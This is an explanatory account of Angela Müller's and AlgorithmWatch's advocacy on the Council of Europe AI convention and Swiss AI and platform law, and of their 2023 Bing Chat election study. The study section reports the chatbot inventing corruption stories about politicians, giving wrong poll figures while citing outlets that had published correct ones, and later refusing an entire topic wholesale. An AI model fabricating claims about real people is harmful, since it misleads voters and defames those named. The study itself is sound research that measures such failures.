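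The July 2023 draft no longer regulated companies directly or included the specific individual rights. That summer, in *Battle in Strasbourg*, Müller presented another joint statement, in which AlgorithmWatch and ten other organisations urged governments to put people before commercial interests. More than 30 organisations signed an open letter in January 2024.

The largest appeal followed on 5 March, a few days before the final round. More than 90 organisations and some academics signed the *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024) from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). The signatories included Reporters Without Borders, the European Broadcasting Union and EUROMIL, a federation of soldiers' associations and trade unions. They asked for the convention to cover the public and private sectors equally, with no blanket exemptions for national security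 or defence.

### Should the convention cover companies?

Müller also made the first of these demands in her own name. Companies supply most AI systems and use many of them, so a treaty limited to public authorities would miss many of AI's effects on people. She described three options in the December 2023 draft. The convention could cover both public authorities and companies, cover only public authorities unless a state chose to add companies, or contain one of several compromises with their own exceptions. In *Europe's Approach to AI regulation*, a January 2024 press release, Müller and Pannatier criticised the freedom the draft left to states, and Müller warned of a "blank check for Big Tech".

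The United States led the opposition. It threatened not to sign if the treaty covered companies, as did Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). Hoxtell found from interviews, reported in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), that the Biden administration did not want a treaty to get ahead of domestic policy. Congress had not decided how to regulate AI, so the administration could rely only on existing law. It also thought that democracies could more easily agree on how governments should use AI, and it saw such an agreement as useful in the rivalry with China.

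The European Commission prepared to resist the exclusion of companies, according to Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*. But the Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany and France, cared more about attracting many signatories than about an ambitious text. They could compromise because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU anyway. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime was a precedent for a treaty with wide reach, as it has 76 parties, far more than the organisation has members.

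Müller suspected that technology companies' spending on lobbying helped explain why governments kept retreating from strict rules. Three American industry groups did urge Secretary of State Antony Blinken to oppose binding duties for companies, as SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts* reported. They argued that the United States should not surrender regulatory authority to an unelected European body. But an administration without a national AI law had reason enough to resist such duties even if nobody had lobbied it.

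### Should national security be exempt?

Müller objected to the security exemption on the grounds that "national security" is a vague term that states interpret differently. States also tend to invoke it in policing and migration, where the people affected are more likely than others to suffer violations of their rights. In *The Council of Europe's Convention on AI*, the press release that accompanied the March letter, Müller and Pannatier named facial recognition in public spaces, border protection and the scanning of social media profiles as uses that a government could label national security.

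The critics accepted that security can justify limits on rights. In September 2023, civil society groups had proposed either leaving national security out of the text or treating it as a ground for restricting rights. Such a restriction would need a clear legal basis and have to be necessary and proportionate, the usual test in human rights law. A government could then have kept an investigation secret, for instance, but would have had to justify each restriction.

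The EU did not share Müller's position on this question. The Commission wanted the treaty to match the AI Act, which also has a security exclusion. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* attributes the draft's wide exemptions for security and defence to that aim.

### What the adopted text requires

The foreign ministers of the member states adopted the convention on 17 May 2024. Article 3 sets its scope:

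- The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a jobseeker score for an employment office.
- For all other companies, a state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It declares whether it will apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration later.
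- A state need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The text adds the understanding that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.
- National defence is outside the convention altogether, with no such condition.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also outside, unless tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

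The negotiators therefore rejected the option that Müller had criticised most, which would have let a state ignore companies entirely. But they did not define "other appropriate measures". After the adoption she objected that states could choose between soft measures and binding laws, as heise online's *EU signs AI convention* reported. She was right, and Article 1 extends this choice beyond companies. It lets a state give effect to the whole convention through "legislative, administrative or other measures", so even the rules for public authorities need not all be written into law.

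The condition in the security clause adds little, because human rights law binds those states anyway. The clause does free a state from the convention's own duties, including documentation, risk assessment and independent oversight. If a border agency used software to scan travellers' social media profiles and called this national security, a traveller could still invoke the right to privacy. But the convention would not require the agency to document the software or give the traveller information that would help to contest a decision. The clause is also broader than the AI Act's exclusion, which covers only systems used exclusively for security.

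Where the convention does apply, Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations, but only to the extent that a state's other international obligations already do. States must ensure that systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented. The people affected should receive this information "where appropriate and applicable", in enough detail to contest a decision. They must also have an effective way to complain. The convention does not restore the right to human review that early drafts contained.

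The rules on risk in Article 16 come closer to what Müller wanted. States must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks throughout a system's life. These measures must take account of the context in which the system operates and, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights it may affect. The article has no fixed list of high-risk uses, so it is closer to the case-by-case check that she worked on with Loi and colleagues than to the AI Act. States must also assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban, but the convention itself does not ban any uses.

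Enforcement is mostly a national matter. Each state must have an independent oversight mechanism with sufficient powers, expertise and resources. Representatives of the states will also meet as the Conference of the Parties. Each state reports to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can recommend how to interpret and apply the convention, but it cannot impose fines. States are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

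### One hiring tool in two countries

Suppose private employers in two countries use the same program to rank applicants. It marks down people with career breaks, so it puts many women near the bottom.

The first country declares that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, as Norway did when it signed. It passes a law that requires employers to test such programs for discrimination, keep the results and tell applicants that software ranked them. A woman whose application is rejected asks how the ranking worked and complains to a supervisory authority, which demands the test results and finds the problem.

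The second country chooses "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine did. It publishes guidelines for recruiters and relies on its existing law against discrimination. A rejected woman there may also sue, but no one has to tell her about the program, so she probably never suspects that one was used. Both governments could report that they had addressed the risk. The Conference of the Parties might recommend a stricter law to the second country but could not impose one.

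The declaration alone does not determine how well a country protects people. Ukraine has not specified its measures and could still pass a strict law. The EU chose the same option as Norway, but its declaration names the AI Act as the means of applying the principles to companies (Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The Act's exemptions for private employers and the delay to its main duties therefore limit how far the declaration protects job applicants.

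### How well her criticism holds up

The Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, had reached much the same view as Müller before the ministers adopted the text. Its legal affairs committee endorsed a draft opinion by Ævarsdóttir that called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole". The opinion also gave a legal reason that Müller's press statements had not spelled out: the Strasbourg court already requires states to protect people from abuses by private actors, so a treaty based on that court's standards should not make that protection optional.

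The draft opinion also proposed a narrower security clause, under which a state could restrict the convention's application only if the activity was "necessary" to protect national security or defence. The adopted clause covers everything "related to" security. The committee wanted to delete the separate exclusion for defence and add protection for whistleblowers. The ministers adopted none of its proposed changes to the articles. The committee still welcomed the convention for its global reach and hoped that regular reports and pressure from other states would strengthen it over time.

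The two studies of late 2025 support part of Müller's case. Hoxtell expects the exemptions to limit the convention's effect but thinks its flexibility makes it easier to join and to adapt to new technology. He also writes that the convention exempts most private sector activities. That overstates the exemption, since every state has to address the risks that companies create.

Stoyanova agrees that the level of protection fell between the first drafts and the final text, but disputes that general wording must mean weak duties. The convention requires consistency with human rights law, so its duties can become more precise as that law develops, and its principles can in turn guide the interpretation of human rights. This is close to Müller's point about the Strasbourg judges. Developing the duties this way is slow, though, because a victim first has to discover what the software did and then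 take a case through the national courts.

Marc Rotenberg, the founder of CAIDP, signed the March letter but later wrote a favourable introduction to the treaty. His *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) stresses that it covers both the public and private sectors and requires independent oversight. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *The Forum welcomes the first-ever international legally binding treaty on AI* (2024) also praised the treaty but asked states to apply it to the private sector. ECNL's *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (2024) was much harsher and likened the result to an empty eggshell. The Council of Europe defends giving states a choice in how they apply the treaty to companies, saying this is necessary because legal systems differ around the world.

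### Signatures without ratifications

The strongest argument for the compromise was that it would bring in states that would otherwise stay out. All five governments that had reportedly threatened not to sign have since signed. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel signed on 5 September 2024, the day the convention opened, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Switzerland signed on 27 March 2025. By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe member states, five non-members and the EU.

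But a signatory becomes a party only when it ratifies, and of the 21 only the EU, which already had the AI Act, has done that. CADE's *European Parliament backs EU accession to Council of Europe AI convention* (2026) reported that the Parliament gave its approval in March 2026, and the EU ratified on 15 May. So the concession on companies has produced signatures but no binding commitment from any of the five governments.

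The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five, but the EU is not a member state, so four more are needed, including at least three from member states. The convention enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if all four arrived in December 2026, the earliest date would be 1 April 2027. Switzerland could provide one of the four. It made no declaration on private companies when it signed and will have to choose between the two options when it ratifies.

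## Swiss AI and platform law, election chatbots and existential risk, 2023 to 2026

The convention also asks states to protect people's ability to form political opinions freely. AlgorithmWatch tested a possible threat to that ability in 2023, in the weeks before elections in Switzerland and the German states of Bavaria and Hesse.

### The Bing Chat study

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, Bing Chat (now Copilot), to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot searched the web and used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to write answers with links to sources. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *Generative AI and elections* (2023) examined whether voters could rely on it. AI Forensics is a European non-profit that investigates influential algorithms. The Swiss public broadcasters SRF and RTS also took part, AlgorithmWatch said when it released the first results.

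Academics and journalists helped write questions that voters might ask, such as how to vote, who was standing, what the polls showed and which party to choose for environmental policy. From 21 August to 2 October, automated browsers with Swiss and German internet addresses put these questions to Bing Chat in its default setting. Bing's defences against automated access often interrupted this work, so the researchers could use only 867 of their 3,515 prepared questions. By repeating questions they collected 5,759 answers, and thirteen coders classified 1,374 of them.

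| Language | Answers coded | Accurate | Evasive | With a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% |
| All | 1,374 | 30% | 39% | 31% |

About half of the non-evasive answers contained an error. This count is slightly harsh, because the coders also classed a correct answer as evasive if it came with a warning that the information might change or be incomplete.

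Some errors were serious. On 12 September the chatbot put the Freie Wähler party at 4 percent in Bavaria, when forecasts ranged from 12 to 17 percent. In Hesse it often named a lead candidate who had retired from politics more than a year earlier. It also produced a false story that a Swiss member of parliament had taken lobbyists' money to promote legal cannabis products. It often attributed a wrong figure to a news outlet that had published the right one, so readers who saw the link but didn't open it had more reason to believe the error.

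These rates do not show how many voters the chatbot misled. The researchers chose the questions, deliberately asked about scandals and repeated some questions daily. They did not measure how many people used Bing Chat to decide their vote. But its answers did not improve as the elections approached, so a shortage of published information was not the problem.

AlgorithmWatch told Microsoft about some of the errors in early October. The company replied that it had improved the chatbot and corrected some of the answers. The researchers then repeated the questions they had reported and added 14 that Microsoft had not seen. Poll figures were more accurate, and the chatbot no longer recommended extremist Telegram channels, apparently because it refused all questions on that subject. It still matched Swiss candidates with the wrong cantons and made up corruption stories. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Chatbot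 produces misinformation about elections* concluded that little had changed. That understates the corrections, although fixing individual answers did not protect politicians from false scandals that nobody had reported to Microsoft.

Müller and the report's other contributors called voluntary codes of conduct "toothless" and asked for laws that set clear rules for generative AI and make someone responsible for what it produces. Today's chatbots run on much stronger models than GPT-4, so the error rates from 2023 don't show how well they perform.

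### What Müller and Pannatier asked for

In November 2023 the Federal Council ordered a review of how Switzerland could regulate AI. A year later, shortly before the review was due, Müller and her colleague Estelle Pannatier set out what they wanted in AlgorithmWatch CH's *Welche KI wollen wir?* ("Which AI do we want?", 2024).

They preferred targeted changes in several areas of law, together with general rules such as protection against discrimination, to a Swiss AI Act, arguing that a single law would hardly achieve all their aims. They wanted the rules to depend on a system's effects instead of a technical definition of AI, and they wanted Parliament to write them into statutes and not leave too much to standards bodies. These points follow from Müller's criticism of the EU's law. As a first step, they said, Switzerland should sign and ratify the convention.

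Their main demands were:

- **Discrimination:** protection that also binds private companies, as in AlgorithmWatch CH's paper of 2023.
- **Public authorities:** the impact assessments, public register, notice and explanations that Müller had also wanted from the EU.
- **Work:** stronger rights for employees to be informed and heard when an employer uses algorithms.
- **Generative AI:** a duty on providers to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and to show after any harm that they had done enough to prevent it.
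- **Bans:** biometric recognition in public spaces, most emotion recognition, some predictive policing and some social scoring, including the sale and export of the technology.
- **Market power:** competition rules that stop dominant companies from favouring their own services, and more public research and infrastructure.

AlgorithmWatch CH had already taken the demand on discrimination to the Federal Council in September 2024, in an appeal backed by 45 organisations, more than 70 figures from science and business, and members of parliament from six parties. The paper covers in much less detail what these duties would cost companies, which is its opponents' main concern.

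### The Federal Council's plan and the case for existing law

On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council decided to ratify the Council of Europe AI convention and to change Swiss law sector by sector where possible. Switzerland will have no counterpart to the EU AI Act. General rules will cover only key areas for fundamental rights, such as data protection, according to the Federal Office of Communications page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

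The decision is close in structure to what Müller and Pannatier had proposed. But the Swiss business federation economiesuisse also praised it, in *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* ("Good news from the Federal Council"), for relying on existing law with targeted changes. Both sides could find something to like because the Federal Council had settled the form of the rules and left most of their content open.

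On 28 October 2026 it became clear that the draft act will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The 2024 position paper covers all of these subjects, but it also proposes bans and measures against market power, which are not on the list. The government also postponed the consultation from the end of 2026 to spring 2027. Parliament can debate a bill only after that, so new duties are probably years away.

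The voluntary measures have moved faster. OFCOM has published a survey of AI rules and plans across the federal administration, and a guide to writing a code of conduct, with ready-made passages at three levels of detail. Such a code can help a company that already wants to use AI carefully, but landlords don't have to adopt one, so it does little for a tenant rejected by a careless landlord's software.

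In June 2026 Müller blamed lobbying for the slow pace. The headline of her interview with Heimann for the news site watson, *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»* ("AI is not an unstoppable force of nature"), quotes her words "result of intensive lobbying". Business did argue against broad rules, and the February 2025 decision gave it much of what it wanted. That makes influence plausible but does not prove that lobbying caused the delay. The Federal Council had also waited for the convention, which the Council of Europe adopted only in May 2024, and had commissioned a legal analysis, a survey of sectors and a comparison of 20 countries.

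The federation also has a serious economic argument. economiesuisse's *KI in der Schweiz* (2025) says that AI can make work cheaper and more efficient, and that other countries will allow people to use AI's potential if Switzerland does not. It warns against hasty or excessive regulation and wants any changes to existing laws to be selective and flexible. In a field that changes this fast, a narrow amendment is easier to correct than a large new statute. Anthamatten adds in *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* that AI could ease the shortage of skilled workers and help with climate change and health care, citing two studies that economiesuisse and its partners produced in 2024.

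Those studies concern the economic potential of AI and are weaker evidence on the cost of a particular rule. A duty to test hiring software for discrimination, for example, would take away only a small part of the gains from AI in hospitals or factories. The justice department (EJPD) agrees with economiesuisse only in part. Its analysis found that Swiss law already applies fully to AI, but that Switzerland would have to change it to ratify the convention and to meet the challenges of AI more generally. The clearest gap is the lack of a general ban on discrimination by private companies, since existing law has no such rule to apply to AI.

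### The planned law on platforms and search engines

A separate bill deals with the services where people get much of their political information. The government first announced a draft for spring 2024, then for the end of that year, and published it on 29 October 2025. The consultation ran until February 2026. The bill's main aim is to strengthen the rights of users of very large services, according to the explanatory report by OFCOM (BAKOM in German), *Erläuternder Bericht zur Eröffnung des Vernehmlassungsverfahrens* (2025).

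The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 is the model for the Swiss plan. The table compares the act with the plan after the changes the Federal Council announced on 14 October 2026.

| Subject | Swiss plan | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Only those that at least 10 percent of residents use each month, or roughly 900,000 people | Services of many sizes, with the strictest duties from 45 million EU users, about 10 percent of the population |
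| Illegal content | Platforms must let users report all content they suspect is illegal | Similar |
| Deleted posts and blocked accounts | Platforms must give reasons | Similar |
| Transparency | Disclosure of how recommendation systems work, and a public archive of advertisements | Similar for the largest services |
| Minors | No advertising based on profiling; very large services must assess and reduce risks | Similar |
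| Other risks, such as those to elections | No general duty to assess and reduce them | The largest services must assess and reduce them |

The October changes widened the reporting procedure, which had covered only certain offences such as hate speech, and added the two measures for minors. Hediger reports in *Bundesrat will Jugendschutz ausbauen* that the government confirmed the law will cover AI search engines but refused to extend it to smaller services. Most parliamentary parties, cantons and national associations had supported the draft. The government plans to have the bill ready for parliament by June 2027.

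In January 2026, AlgorithmWatch CH also expressly welcomed the planned measures in *Gemeinsam für konstruktive digitale Räume*, a joint statement with Digitale Gesellschaft, Stiftung für Konsumentenschutz and Opendata.ch. The four organisations asked for a law without gaps for AI. The government has met that request at least in part. A service like Bing Chat would come under the law if enough people used it, but coverage of other chatbots may depend on how the final bill defines a search engine.

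Müller and Pannatier had gone further in their 2024 position paper. They wanted researchers, journalists and civil society organisations to have a legal right to platform data. They also wanted the authorities to be able to identify "systemic risks", or dangers that a service creates for society, and hold companies responsible for them. In the consultation, the Democratic Lawyers of Switzerland (DJS, 2026) similarly asked for a duty to reduce systemic risks and report on the results. They also wanted the government to consider covering smaller but influential services.

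The government has accepted such a duty only for risks to minors. In *Plattformregulierung* (2026), a comment in Bilanz, the journalist Olivia Ruffiner calls this a large gap. In *Eine Wildwestinsel mitten in Europa* (2026), Albisser complains that the bill leaves the companies' business models untouched but considers it better than no law.

The errors in the Bing Chat study illustrate the gap. Suppose a very large AI search engine gives Swiss voters the wrong election date. The planned reporting procedure would not help, because it applies to communication platforms, not search engines, and a wrong date is not illegal content. A false story accusing a politician of corruption might be illegal, but someone would first have to notice it. A general duty to assess risks would require the company to look for such errors before the election.

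The EU's experience suggests that a duty to assess risks is not enough on its own. In 2023, the Digital Services Act already required Bing to assess risks to elections. Bing's first transparency report, published that November, mentioned Bing Chat only once and gave no plan for protecting elections from the chatbot's errors. Switzerland would therefore also need an authority to check whether companies have assessed the risks properly.

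### Existential risk and corporate power

Müller emphasizes AI's present effects rather than existential risk, the possibility that very capable systems could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. In the English summary of their 2024 paper, *Which AI do we want?*, Müller and Pannatier write that there is "often speculation" about the future of AI but that AI is "already having a real impact on people and society today".

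She explained her own worries on Steiger and Von Gunten's podcast *DAT419 KI*, recorded before an audience in Zurich and published in September 2026. The concentration of power in a few companies frightens her more than the technology, which she finds rather fascinating. She named Google, Microsoft, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, and pointed out that such companies invest in one another. She is most concerned about their effect on public debate. She said that a flood of synthetic content makes it harder to notice what is relevant, and that a democracy needs facts everyone can refer to.

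She added that AI is "not a force of nature" but a product from which many people make money, and she suspected that skilful public relations departments were partly behind the constant stream of AI news. Later that month she was a guest on Digitale Gesellschaft's *NP085 Studiogast Angela Müller, KI und Demokratie, Gesundheitsdossier-Verschlüsselung* (2026). In the episode description, the hosts listed what remains of the "AI doomsday panic" among the topics.

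In the watson interview she had called the companies' combination of economic, public and political power unique. She proposed conditions for the companies to meet before a product reaches the market, and further conditions for those who use it. She also wanted support for journalism and civic education, and stronger public research so that publicly funded AI can compete with the companies' AI.

These arguments concern priorities and responsibility, and do not show that a catastrophe is unlikely. Someone who fears one can accept them all and still think that Müller's agenda leaves out something important. A court can compensate a woman whom a hiring program rejected unfairly, but a disaster that kills millions cannot be undone, so the rules against it have to be in place beforehand, even while the evidence is uncertain. Müller accepts this kind of reasoning elsewhere, since the campaign against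 facial recognition calls for a ban before anyone has measured the chilling effect.

Not every severe risk comes from corporate power. Suppose a university uses public money to build a powerful model and lets anyone download it, and a terrorist uses it to design a dangerous virus. No technology giant has profited. Criminal law can punish the terrorist afterwards, but only a test before the model's release could have revealed the danger in time.

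People who share Müller's priorities can reply that parliaments have limited time, and that companies may prefer a debate about distant dangers to one about their liability today. This is a fair warning about what politicians focus on, but a weaker objection to having rules for both. The EU's AI Act has both. It regulates hiring software and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. In Switzerland, a parliamentary motion has raised severe AI risks ahead of the international AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

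In practice, both agendas include binding conditions before a product's release, outside scrutiny and consequences for companies that ignore known risks. The position paper's proposed duty for providers of generative AI to assess risks to fundamental rights could serve both. Those rights include the right to life, so the assessment could reasonably cover AI help with biological weapons as well as discrimination.

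They may still conflict over market power. The richest companies can most easily afford demanding safety tests, so such tests could strengthen the concentration that Müller wants to break up. Publicly funded AI would weaken that concentration, but it would also mean more developers whose models must be checked.
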